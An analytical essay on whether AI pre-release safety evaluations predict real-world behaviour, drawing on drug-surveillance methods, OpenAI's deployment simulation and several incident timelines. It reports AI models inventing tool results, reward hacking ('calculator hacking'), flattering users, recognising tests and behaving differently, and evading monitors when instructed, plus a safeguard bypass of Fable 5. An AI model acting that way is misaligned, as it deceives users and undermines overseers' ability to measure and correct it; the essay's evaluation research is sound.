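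Asking for consent would protect people better, but it would probably leave out many of the people who matter most. During her relapse, the woman in the American case believed that ChatGPT was taking over her phone, and someone in that state is unlikely to agree to share her chat history. Linkage would also miss third parties, who have no account to match. To count them, police forces and crime surveys would have to ask victims whether AI played a part, and many wouldn't know.

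## Whether usage data can validate pre-release evaluations

Linking conversations to hospital records could show what a model did to people only after its release. Before release, the developer has only its evaluations to go on, and it needs to know whether their results predict anything. There is a hopeful argument that AI developers can find this out much faster than drug companies can. It has four premises:

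1. An evaluation deserves trust if its results predict what happens after release.
2. A large user base supplies those results within weeks, while a drug's outcomes may take years.
3. What the developer observes in use is what matters.
4. The next model, and the way people use it, will resemble the last.

If all four are true, a developer that has compared its tests with real use over several releases can rely on those tests for the next one. Tests that predict real use in this way have predictive validity. This differs from reliability, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) explains, because a test can give the same score every time and still miss much of what it should measure.

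The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of a test without predictive validity. Researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as more reliable models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

### How drug researchers test a surrogate

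Drug researchers have the same problem with surrogate endpoints, such as tumour shrinkage used as a stand-in for longer survival. In a cancer drug trial, patients whose tumours shrink may well live longer than the others. But that doesn't show that shrinkage is a good surrogate, because patients with milder disease might respond better and also live longer whatever treatment they received.

Researchers therefore compare many trials, recording how much each trial's drug improved the surrogate and how much it improved survival. Tumour shrinkage in the next trial is informative about survival if the drugs that shrank tumours most in earlier trials also added the most months of life. Measuring shrinkage precisely in each trial can't make up for the lack of that pattern. *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of meta-analysis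 as the best-known method. It estimates the link between the surrogate and survival across patients separately from the link across trials.

Many drugs that the FDA approved early based on a surrogate never reached full approval after trials with real clinical endpoints, according to *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026). A surrogate that works in one group of patients can also fail in another, as *SurroPilot* (2026) notes of cancers with different molecular features.

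*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the method to AI products. Each change to a product, such as a new model or new instructions, takes the place of a drug trial. The developer records how much each change affected the test score and the outcome among real users, then looks for a relationship between the two across many changes. It isn't enough for a grader to agree with human judges, or for a benchmark to rank models the way people do, because neither shows that a better score leads to a better outcome.

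Schultzberg tried this on 183 experiments in which a website had shown visitors different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. Both measurements were precise, yet changes in the rating explained only about 2% of the variation in changes in clicks. By his rule, the website could safely skip the live experiment only if a headline's rating rose by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. This result isn't surprising, because the rating measured clarity while clicks measured curiosity, but a safety test can also measure something different from what it is meant to predict.

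Validating a safety evaluation means testing whether a change in its score from one release to the next predicts a change in how often the tested behavior occurs in production.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI tried to answer this with a method called deployment simulation, published in June 2026. Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 to look up three phone contracts and compare them. The researchers keep the conversation up to the user's last message and have the unreleased GPT-5.4 write a new reply to replace GPT-5.2's. They do this with a large random sample of conversations, and a grader checks each new reply for a list of behaviours. If GPT-5.4 invents the result of a web search in 20 of 100,000 replies, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of GPT-5.4's real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

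Usage data has an advantage over ordinary evaluations because its prompts are typical of real use. Developers usually write test prompts by hand or choose them because they are difficult, so a 10% failure rate on such a test doesn't mean that users will see failures 10% of the time.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 categories the researchers tracked, 11 were kinds of forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine were mostly kinds of dishonesty or poor work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

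The study left out a good deal of traffic: business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise or the API, the coding agent Codex, OpenAI's own employees, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The results therefore apply to ordinary ChatGPT conversations with users who share their data.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Nobody could have adjusted the April forecasts to fit the outcomes, but they weren't available when OpenAI decided to release the model.

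The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's standard set of hard prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. It covered only nine categories of forbidden content. The other assumed that each behaviour would be as common in the new model as in the last one.

### What the forecasts got right

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In the nine categories that the hard prompts also covered, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 on 13 occasions over three releases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model produced any in response to the hard prompts, so the test couldn't detect a change, although the rate in real use rose more than fivefold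 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

A developer can't know before release which rates will change a lot, so it is more useful to know how often a forecast of a large change comes true. In the same nine categories, the simulation forecast about a dozen changes of a factor of 1.5 or more. The published rates moved in the forecast direction in all but two of these cases, though some moved much less than forecast. For example, the simulation predicted that unsafe replies about self-harm would fall by more than four-fifths from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but they fell by about a tenth.

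The correlation between forecast and actual rates across all 20 categories and three releases was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Most of this high correlation comes from differences between categories. Invented facts are common and extremist content is rare in every model, so any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for the assumption that nothing would change. Schultzberg warns about the same problem, constructing two groups in which the test is useless and showing that pooling them produces a squared correlation of 0.81.

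Drug researchers would test whether forecast changes match real changes. The published rates for the nine categories of forbidden content over three releases give a correlation of about 0.6 between the two. The simulation clearly helps predict what will change, but much less than one would expect from the figure of 0.91.

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

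| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

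The forecast for invented tool results is impressive because the rate tripled, which nobody could have predicted from GPT-5.2's record. The forecast for emotional reliance would have been falsely reassuring, because it was for a slight fall, but the rate rose to two and a half times its old level.

Overall, the simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. It came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but the registered test, which measured how probable each forecast had made the observed number of cases, gave a p-value of 0.66. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three. The test gives most weight to common behaviours, so the large error on invented facts cancelled out the success on invented tool results. The simulation came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by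 a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

The comparison with hard prompts gave a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. It had been 0.006 before the researchers corrected a mistake in their calculations for the hard prompts, and the correction made those prompts look better. Because they made it after seeing the outcomes, they say the result should not count as confirmatory. They also found that they had miscopied one of GPT-5.2's rates, an error that favoured the simulation. To their credit, they published all three versions of the analysis.

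### Calculator hacking and the replay environment

The largest error was for a behavior that appeared with GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to do what scored well in training rather than what its trainers wanted. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the predicted rate. The simulation had also predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, whereas the rate rose.

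An error like this can have two causes. People may use the new model in ways that old conversations don't reflect, or the replay may not reproduce the conditions of real use, such as the model's connection to a live web browser. The researchers separated the two by using GPT-5.4 to replay its own past conversations with users. The users, requests and model were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference in rates had to come from the replay or from chance.

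Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the replay. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that differed from what ChatGPT uses in production, which they say they have since fixed. They calculate that with a perfect replay, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error across all the forecasts of a factor of 1.5, so if 15 cases were forecast, the actual number might typically be 10. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, put the median error from the replay alone at a factor of 1.2.

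Replay is hardest when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, each of which depends on the state of files and websites at that moment. An unreleased model acting on live systems might do the damage that the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' responses.

The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They showed a model one real and one simulated version of each task and asked which was real. At first the model mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, once the model that imitated the tools could consult the original session, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past tool responses and read-only network connections. This is good evidence that the simulations look realistic, but a realistic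 simulation may still produce the wrong rate of misbehaviour. The researchers got better evidence about that rate by replaying GPT-5.4's coding tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, which misbehaved at rates close to the real ones.

Calculator hacking is also the only positive evidence that replay can reveal a fault nobody has defined. The researchers ran an automated search over simulated GPT-5.1 conversations and found that it would have revealed the behaviour before release, but they already knew about it when they ran the search, and it was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they had predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, and they found none. That finding depends on the assumption that the search never misses a behaviour appearing at least ten times in the sample.

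### Models that recognise a test

Models that recognise a test may behave differently in it, so OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. It also labelled at least 98.9% of each group of traditional evaluations, which ranged from mathematics problems to tests of deception, as evaluations. The clues were mostly crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people who were testing ChatGPT themselves or wanted help with school assignments.

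This shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, but not that it thinks about tests while working. The researchers therefore also searched its reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. It spontaneously mentioned being in an alignment test in 27% of the tests for scheming, which check whether a model will secretly work against the people in charge of it. It did so in only 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. A comment under an online post of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that the simulated figure is lower because the early replays probably contained fewer tool errors and other surprises, which make models suspicious in real use as well.

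The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam mentioned tests in evaluations and in real traffic. The report notes in discussing its results that a model may have noticed a test even if it doesn't mention it.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how agents behave in evaluations and in comparable real situations. The agents were working on long tasks and had to decide what to do when they came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models studied succeeded less often in the evaluations, although most people would expect a model to behave better when it knows somebody is watching. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing did. Correct and false descriptions moved the results in opposite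 directions.

A model's guess about the purpose of a test may matter more than recognizing that it is being tested. For instance, an agent that believes the test is about persistence might ignore a warning that it would obey in real use. This makes recognition harder to correct for, because a developer can't assume that every score overstates the model's safety. Replaying real conversations avoids most of the problem by removing the clues that reveal a test.

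### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gathered these between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to older OpenAI models to people who agreed to have their conversations published. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of the conversations with five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with the rates in real use.

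The WildChat forecasts were less accurate than those from recent private data, but still useful. For the three GPT-5 models that both methods covered, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would show less of a given behaviour, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

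Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models within each category, once by their rates on WildChat and once by their rates in use. The average rank correlation was 0.57. This is more informative than a correlation across all categories, which can be high just because some behaviours are always common. The 0.57 is also fairly close to the correlation of 0.6 between forecast and real changes in the private data. Both correlations suggest that replay predicts moderately well which model will behave better.

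WildChat was least accurate for behaviours connected with tools and long tasks, where errors were about 37 times larger than for other behaviours. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Conversations from 2023 provide little evidence of how an agent will behave hours into a programming task.

Sheahan and Carroll then applied the method to 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic built around invented high-stakes scenarios, and the method ranked them almost as Petri did. This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high. But Sheahan and Carroll note that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up, in which case the agreement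 shows little about rarer, more serious faults. They also worry that their judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### One grader on both sides

In deployment simulation, the same grader scores the forecast and the outcome, so a close match shows that the replay reproduces real conditions, but not that either rate is correct. Suppose the grader detects only half of the replies that contain invented facts. If GPT-5.4 invents facts in 400 of every 100,000 replies, both in the replay and in real use, the grader will count 200 each time, and the forecast will look perfect although the true rate is twice as high.

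A grader can also be worse at judging one model than another. In Schultzberg's example, a grader accepts 90% of good replies and rejects 95% of bad ones. The share of good replies rises from 63% with the old model to 65% with the new one. But the new model writes in a slightly different style, and the grader accepts only 87% of its good replies. The measured score therefore falls by a quarter of a percentage point, although the model has improved by two points. A larger sample would make the measurement more precise but wouldn't correct this error. People have to label samples of replies from both models to detect it.

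The risk grows if new models reveal less in their reasoning. OpenAI's graders read that reasoning to decide, for example, whether the model knew that a statement was false. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when researchers instructed it to. The card also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may well behave better, as OpenAI's other evaluations also suggest, but a model that revealed less would also receive fewer flags, both in the simulation and in use.

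*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) shows how much the choice of grader can matter. The study took five safety benchmarks that all base their categories on AI companies' usage policies, and scored 13 openly available models' answers to each benchmark's prompts with all five scoring methods. On one benchmark's prompts, its own scoring method rated 97% of answers unsafe, while another benchmark's method rated only 12% of the same answers unsafe. Changing the scoring method generally affected the results more than changing the prompts did, though Khan and Hadfield-Menell call that comparison suggestive because they had so few models.

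The highest- and lowest-ranked models kept their places whichever combination Khan and Hadfield-Menell used, but those in the middle moved, and one model adapted for finance shifted by nine places. Benchmarks ranked models similarly for concrete harms such as fraud, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate, where much depends on context. A test's success at predicting fraud would therefore be weak evidence that it can predict hate.

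*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how a scoring rule can reward a model that makes no judgments. In a benchmark the paper examines, models read records of an agent's actions and decide whether the actions were safe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models tested. Such a program would be worthless to a developer because it would also flag every harmless action.

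The wider field has hardly begun to connect benchmark scores with how people use models. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks their designers had defined in advance. They also found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which count a rude joke and a working bomb recipe as equal failures. They propose multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. For example, one older model refused 98% of requests in a self-harm test and 95% in a hate test. Weighted by how common such requests were in WildChat, its failure rates come to about 1 and 7 unsafe answers per 100,000 queries, respectively. Deployment simulation builds in the same correction, because common requests are also common in the sample.

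### Three forecasts from one company

Deployment simulation's 1.3 million conversations are a very large sample for estimating the rate of a behaviour in one model. For testing whether forecasts predict changes, however, each release counts roughly as one data point, like a single drug trial, however many patients took part. OpenAI has published comparisons for three releases, and only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind to the outcome. The 20 categories add some information, but they share the same users, replay software and family of graders, so one fault can affect many of them.

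Patterns in small samples often vanish when more data is added. In Wang and colleagues' first seven models, those that did better on one safety benchmark did worse on another, with a correlation of −0.64, and the researchers thought they had found a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Schultzberg's computer simulations show how much data a developer might need before releasing changes on test results alone. He set a rule that should let through harmful or useless changes at most 5% of the time. The rule exceeded that limit in 20% of simulated histories when he estimated it from 100 past changes, and in 6% when he used 400.

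A developer could test its forecasts without waiting for 400 new models. It also changes the standing instructions, training and tools of the models it already runs, and it could forecast the effect of each change beforehand. A hundred forecasts of small changes would be a better test than three forecasts of large ones, provided that small changes behave like large ones. But the developer would have to keep its measurements fixed. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 document that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation. Improving the method was sensible, but OpenAI lost one of its few chances to test a forecast.

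The decision to release a model also affects which forecasts anyone can check. If a simulation predicts a sharp rise in dangerous advice and the developer retrains the model, the public never uses the original version, so its forecast remains untested. Over time, the record of tested forecasts will contain mainly those that looked acceptable. Schultzberg recommends sending a random share of changes to a live experiment even when the test result seems clear. This would be reasonable for a model that merely looks more annoying, but it would be wrong to expose people to one that looks dangerous just to check the forecast.

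All of this evidence comes from OpenAI's models, and the real rates come from OpenAI's own conversations. Users of Anthropic's or Google's models may ask for different things, and those models may fail in ways that a replay doesn't reproduce. Sheahan and Carroll could rank other companies' models on WildChat, but they couldn't check the rankings because they had no access to those companies' production rates.

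### Which premises hold

To deserve trust, a pre-release test must predict behaviour after release better than a simple alternative does, and it must predict changes in that behaviour. For GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change worked about as well overall as deployment simulation. Predicting changes matters because a developer learns little from a test that mainly confirms that models invent facts more often than they produce extremist propaganda. Deployment simulation predicts changes moderately well, so it is a useful warning system for typical behaviour, but it does not yet justify skipping monitoring after release.

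A large user base supplies results quickly. OpenAI measured GPT-5.4's rates from about 700,000 conversations between one and three weeks after release, and no drug company could collect that much data so fast. But in drug terms, each release is only one trial, however many users it has, and validating the surrogate takes many trials.

The weakest premise is that the developer observes what matters. Graded replies are only a proxy for harm, the sample leaves out business customers and coding agents, and the grader may miss the same errors in both the forecast and the outcome. Independent ratings would help with the last problem. If doctors rated a few hundred replies about medicines from each model, without knowing which model wrote them, their ratings could show whether the grader had missed the same errors before and after release.

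Successive models in the GPT-5 series were similar enough that changes in what people asked contributed less to the largest errors than the replay did. Even so, the rate of a behaviour often varied more from week to week while one model was in use than it did between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those weeks. A large jump in ability would be a harder test. If a new model can run a small business for a month, people will ask it to, and old conversations will not contain such requests. The researchers say that their results are no evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden additions to what a model can do.

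All four premises were about typical behaviour, and they hold much less well for tests of dangerous capability. These tests measure what a model could do in the hands of a determined attacker. OpenAI's testers found, for instance, that GPT-5.6 Sol could discover software flaws and write parts of an attack but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-protected system by itself. If OpenAI then saw no such attack among its users, that wouldn't confirm the result, because the safeguards might have stopped everyone who tried, or nobody skilled enough might have tried. OpenAI also runs many of its evaluations without the safeguards that protect the released product, so those tests and the usage data come from somewhat different systems.

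Real use can still prove a capability test wrong. A single confirmed case in which Sol had broken into a well-protected system on its own would show that the testers had underestimated it. When a test finds a dangerous ability in a model, as OpenAI's did for GPT-6 Astra in hacking, the developer adds protections to prevent the predicted event. Months without an attack would then be equally consistent with an accurate test and strong protections, or with a test that had exaggerated the danger. Controlled experiments, in which skilled testers use the unprotected model against a copy of a real network, would provide better evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise treats stress-testing by adversaries as a separate method from deployment simulation. Failures too rare to appear in a sample of conversations also need separate methods.

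## How fast faults are found and corrected

When a pre-release evaluation misses a fault, users remain exposed to it until somebody notices and corrects it. That takes four steps, and each adds delay. Someone has to report the harm. Analysts have to recognise that the report, usually together with others, amounts to a signal. A regulator or company has to decide what to do. Then the decision has to reach the people who use the product.

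### Drugs take years

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers drugs that at least one country withdrew, nearly all of them between 1953 and 2013. The median time from a drug's launch to the first published report of harm was eight years, and the median time from that report to the first withdrawal was six years. For drugs launched after 1960, the medians were four years and three years. The first interval starts at launch because Onakpoya and colleagues had no dates for the injuries.

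Drugs whose harms were discovered sooner were not withdrawn any faster after discovery. Regulators typically did not use the time between discovery and withdrawal to gather better evidence. For 71% of the drugs, case reports were still the best evidence available when the first country acted.

The delays look shorter for newer drugs partly because of the review's method. A drug launched in 1960 could enter the review even if no country withdrew it for fifty years, while one launched in 2005 had to be withdrawn within about nine years.

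The step from report to signal is the least studied. Sartori, Aronson and Onakpoya (2020) wrote in *Signals of adverse drug reactions communicated by pharmacovigilance stakeholders* that nobody had yet measured it systematically. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* gives the example of rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug that can cause severe muscle breakdown. The label listed this risk when the drug went on sale in the United States in August 2003. The proportional reporting ratio produced a signal five to seven months later. If every report had reached the FDA within 15 days of the reaction, the signal would have appeared four to seven months sooner, so slow reporting caused nearly all the delay.

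The same study gives dates for three drugs with harms that were missing from the original label. One was telithromycin, an antibiotic that can injure the liver. The FDA first issued advice about these harms 20 to 30 months after each drug's launch, and the label changed within five months of that advice.

The last step can take the longest, because each country decides for itself whether to withdraw a drug. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* reports that some drugs banned in one country remain on another's list of essential medicines.

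Withdrawal is also rare. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted 123 safety events, only three of them withdrawals (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). The rest were public safety communications and boxed warnings, the most prominent kind of warning on an American drug label. Seventy-one of the drugs had at least one event, and the median time from approval to event was 4.2 years (Becker's Hospital Review, *1 in 3 new drugs have safety issues after FDA approval*).

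*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved early under the FDA's accelerated programme had a safety action, with a median of 2.2 years to the first. These figures aren't comparable with those from Downing's group, because most of the actions were ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which Downing's group did not count.

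Some harms appear slowly whatever the regulator does. Bouwman and colleagues found that only one medicine in their European database, ingenol mebutate, had left the market for safety reasons. The longest recorded exposure in trials of this gel, which treats a skin condition, was three days. It was approved in 2012 and withdrawn in 2020 because of a higher incidence of skin cancer.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

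OpenAI took less than a week to correct one of its best-known faults, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, had caused it to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI describes the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally gave good results. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and launched the new version.

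The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it, but users quickly noticed it. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) describes how the model's gushing praise became a joke on social media. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that free users had the old version back and that paying subscribers would follow.

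The first three steps took about three days and the fourth took about one. Users could see the flattery, post screenshots of it, and remember how the model had talked the week before, while doctors who prescribed rofecoxib had no such clues.

But users had also helped to create the fault. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. The April update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not publish separate tests of each change. In its first statement, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on "short-term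 feedback".

Users' ratings pushed the model towards flattery, and the users in the A/B test then approved of the result. The complaints came from people who compared examples in public. Sharma and colleagues saw a similar tendency in the thumbs-up ratings that Claude's users gave. A developer that treats approval as evidence of safety will find some faults late and may introduce others through training.

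The rollback also removed only what the update had added. OpenAI called the new version "noticeably more" sycophantic, which leaves open how sycophantic the previous one was. If the old version was already a little too agreeable, that milder fault had lasted for months without causing an outcry.

### Complaints that the tests did not confirm

Anthropic took longer to find and correct three faults affecting Claude. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which the company published in September 2025, explains why Claude had been giving some people worse answers since early August. All three faults were in the software and computers that run the model, not in the model itself.

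The first fault, on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. Anthropic couldn't distinguish the early complaints from the usual ones. On 29 August, a routine change to how it spread traffic across its servers made the fault far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Some users were affected more often than these percentages suggest, because a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Two other faults began in late August. One made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the other sometimes caused it to overlook the most probable next word.

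Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that picks a wrong word and then corrects itself may still pass a test, even though a person watching it work would see the error. Anthropic was also running Claude on three kinds of hardware, and each fault produced different symptoms at different rates across them, so the complaints seemed inconsistent.

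Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can look at conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the conversations that had gone wrong. In response, Anthropic set out to build tools for investigating complaints while preserving users' privacy, along with more sensitive evaluations that would run continuously on the live service.

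Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces similar complaints about its coding assistant to three more changes. Anthropic had reduced how long the model thinks by default, because long waits made the program seem frozen to some users. It had also introduced a bug that made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning, so it kept working without remembering why. Finally, it had instructed the model to keep its answers short, which made its code worse.

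The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several layers of tests and daily use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. The instruction about length had passed weeks of internal testing, and the company found the damage only when it ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Fortune (2026) reported that in the meantime some customers felt "gaslit" and cybersecurity professionals warned about the quality of the code. Anthropic said that specific examples sent in by users had made the fixes possible.

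| Fault | Began | Corrected | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 28–29 April | 5 |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters in replies | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Probable words overlooked | 25 August 2025 | 4–12 September | 10–18 |
| Less thinking by default in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
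| Discarded reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

These faults were found and corrected in days or weeks, much faster than the years it takes with drugs. However, most of them wasted people's time rather than injuring them, and a fault such as stray Thai characters in a reply could be confirmed without a clinical study. In the Anthropic cases, most of the time was spent recognising the signal in the reports. Reports began within days, and most corrections were quick once the engineers knew the cause.

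### Withdrawing a hosted model

A developer can withdraw a model faster than any pharmacy can clear a drug from its shelves, provided the model runs only on servers that the developer controls. A customer's phone or program holds no copy of the model and instead sends the servers requests that name it. To withdraw the model, the developer makes the servers refuse those requests or pass them to an older model. Downloaded models can't be recalled this way.

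On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of organisations working on cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the American government ordered the company, under export controls, to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it cut off everyone. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) ran a script that evening that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order.

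Nothing published suggests that evidence from use prompted the order. It followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On the day of the order, Anthropic wrote that nobody had told it of a bypass that led to a harmful result. This account comes largely from Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

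Drug regulators also sometimes act on laboratory evidence. Of the 462 drug withdrawals that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, 49 were based on animal studies. Acting before anyone is hurt can be right if the laboratory result predicts harm well, but Anthropic disputed that it did in this case. The company found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

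Restoring the models took much longer than removing them. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts more harmless coding work. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and global access to Fable 5 returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 came back for a set of American organisations. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restriction, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

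The episode is good evidence that the fourth delay can shrink to hours, but it is not evidence about the other three, because the government acted without waiting for a harm to occur or be reported. The fourth delay grows when other companies host the model. Anthropic deployed its fix for the misdirected requests on September 4, 2025, and finished installing it on its own services and Google's cloud by September 16, but it was still working on Amazon's when it published its account.

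### Building tests from incidents

After correcting a fault, a developer can also turn the incident into a pre-release evaluation, so that the next model has to pass a test for the same fault.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that could work alone on a task for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access, then paused it after the model took unwanted actions that the existing evaluations had not revealed. The company built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model further, added monitoring of whole tasks rather than single actions, and gave users more control before restoring limited access. OpenAI reports that better results on the incident-based evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use, which is the relationship a good surrogate endpoint needs.

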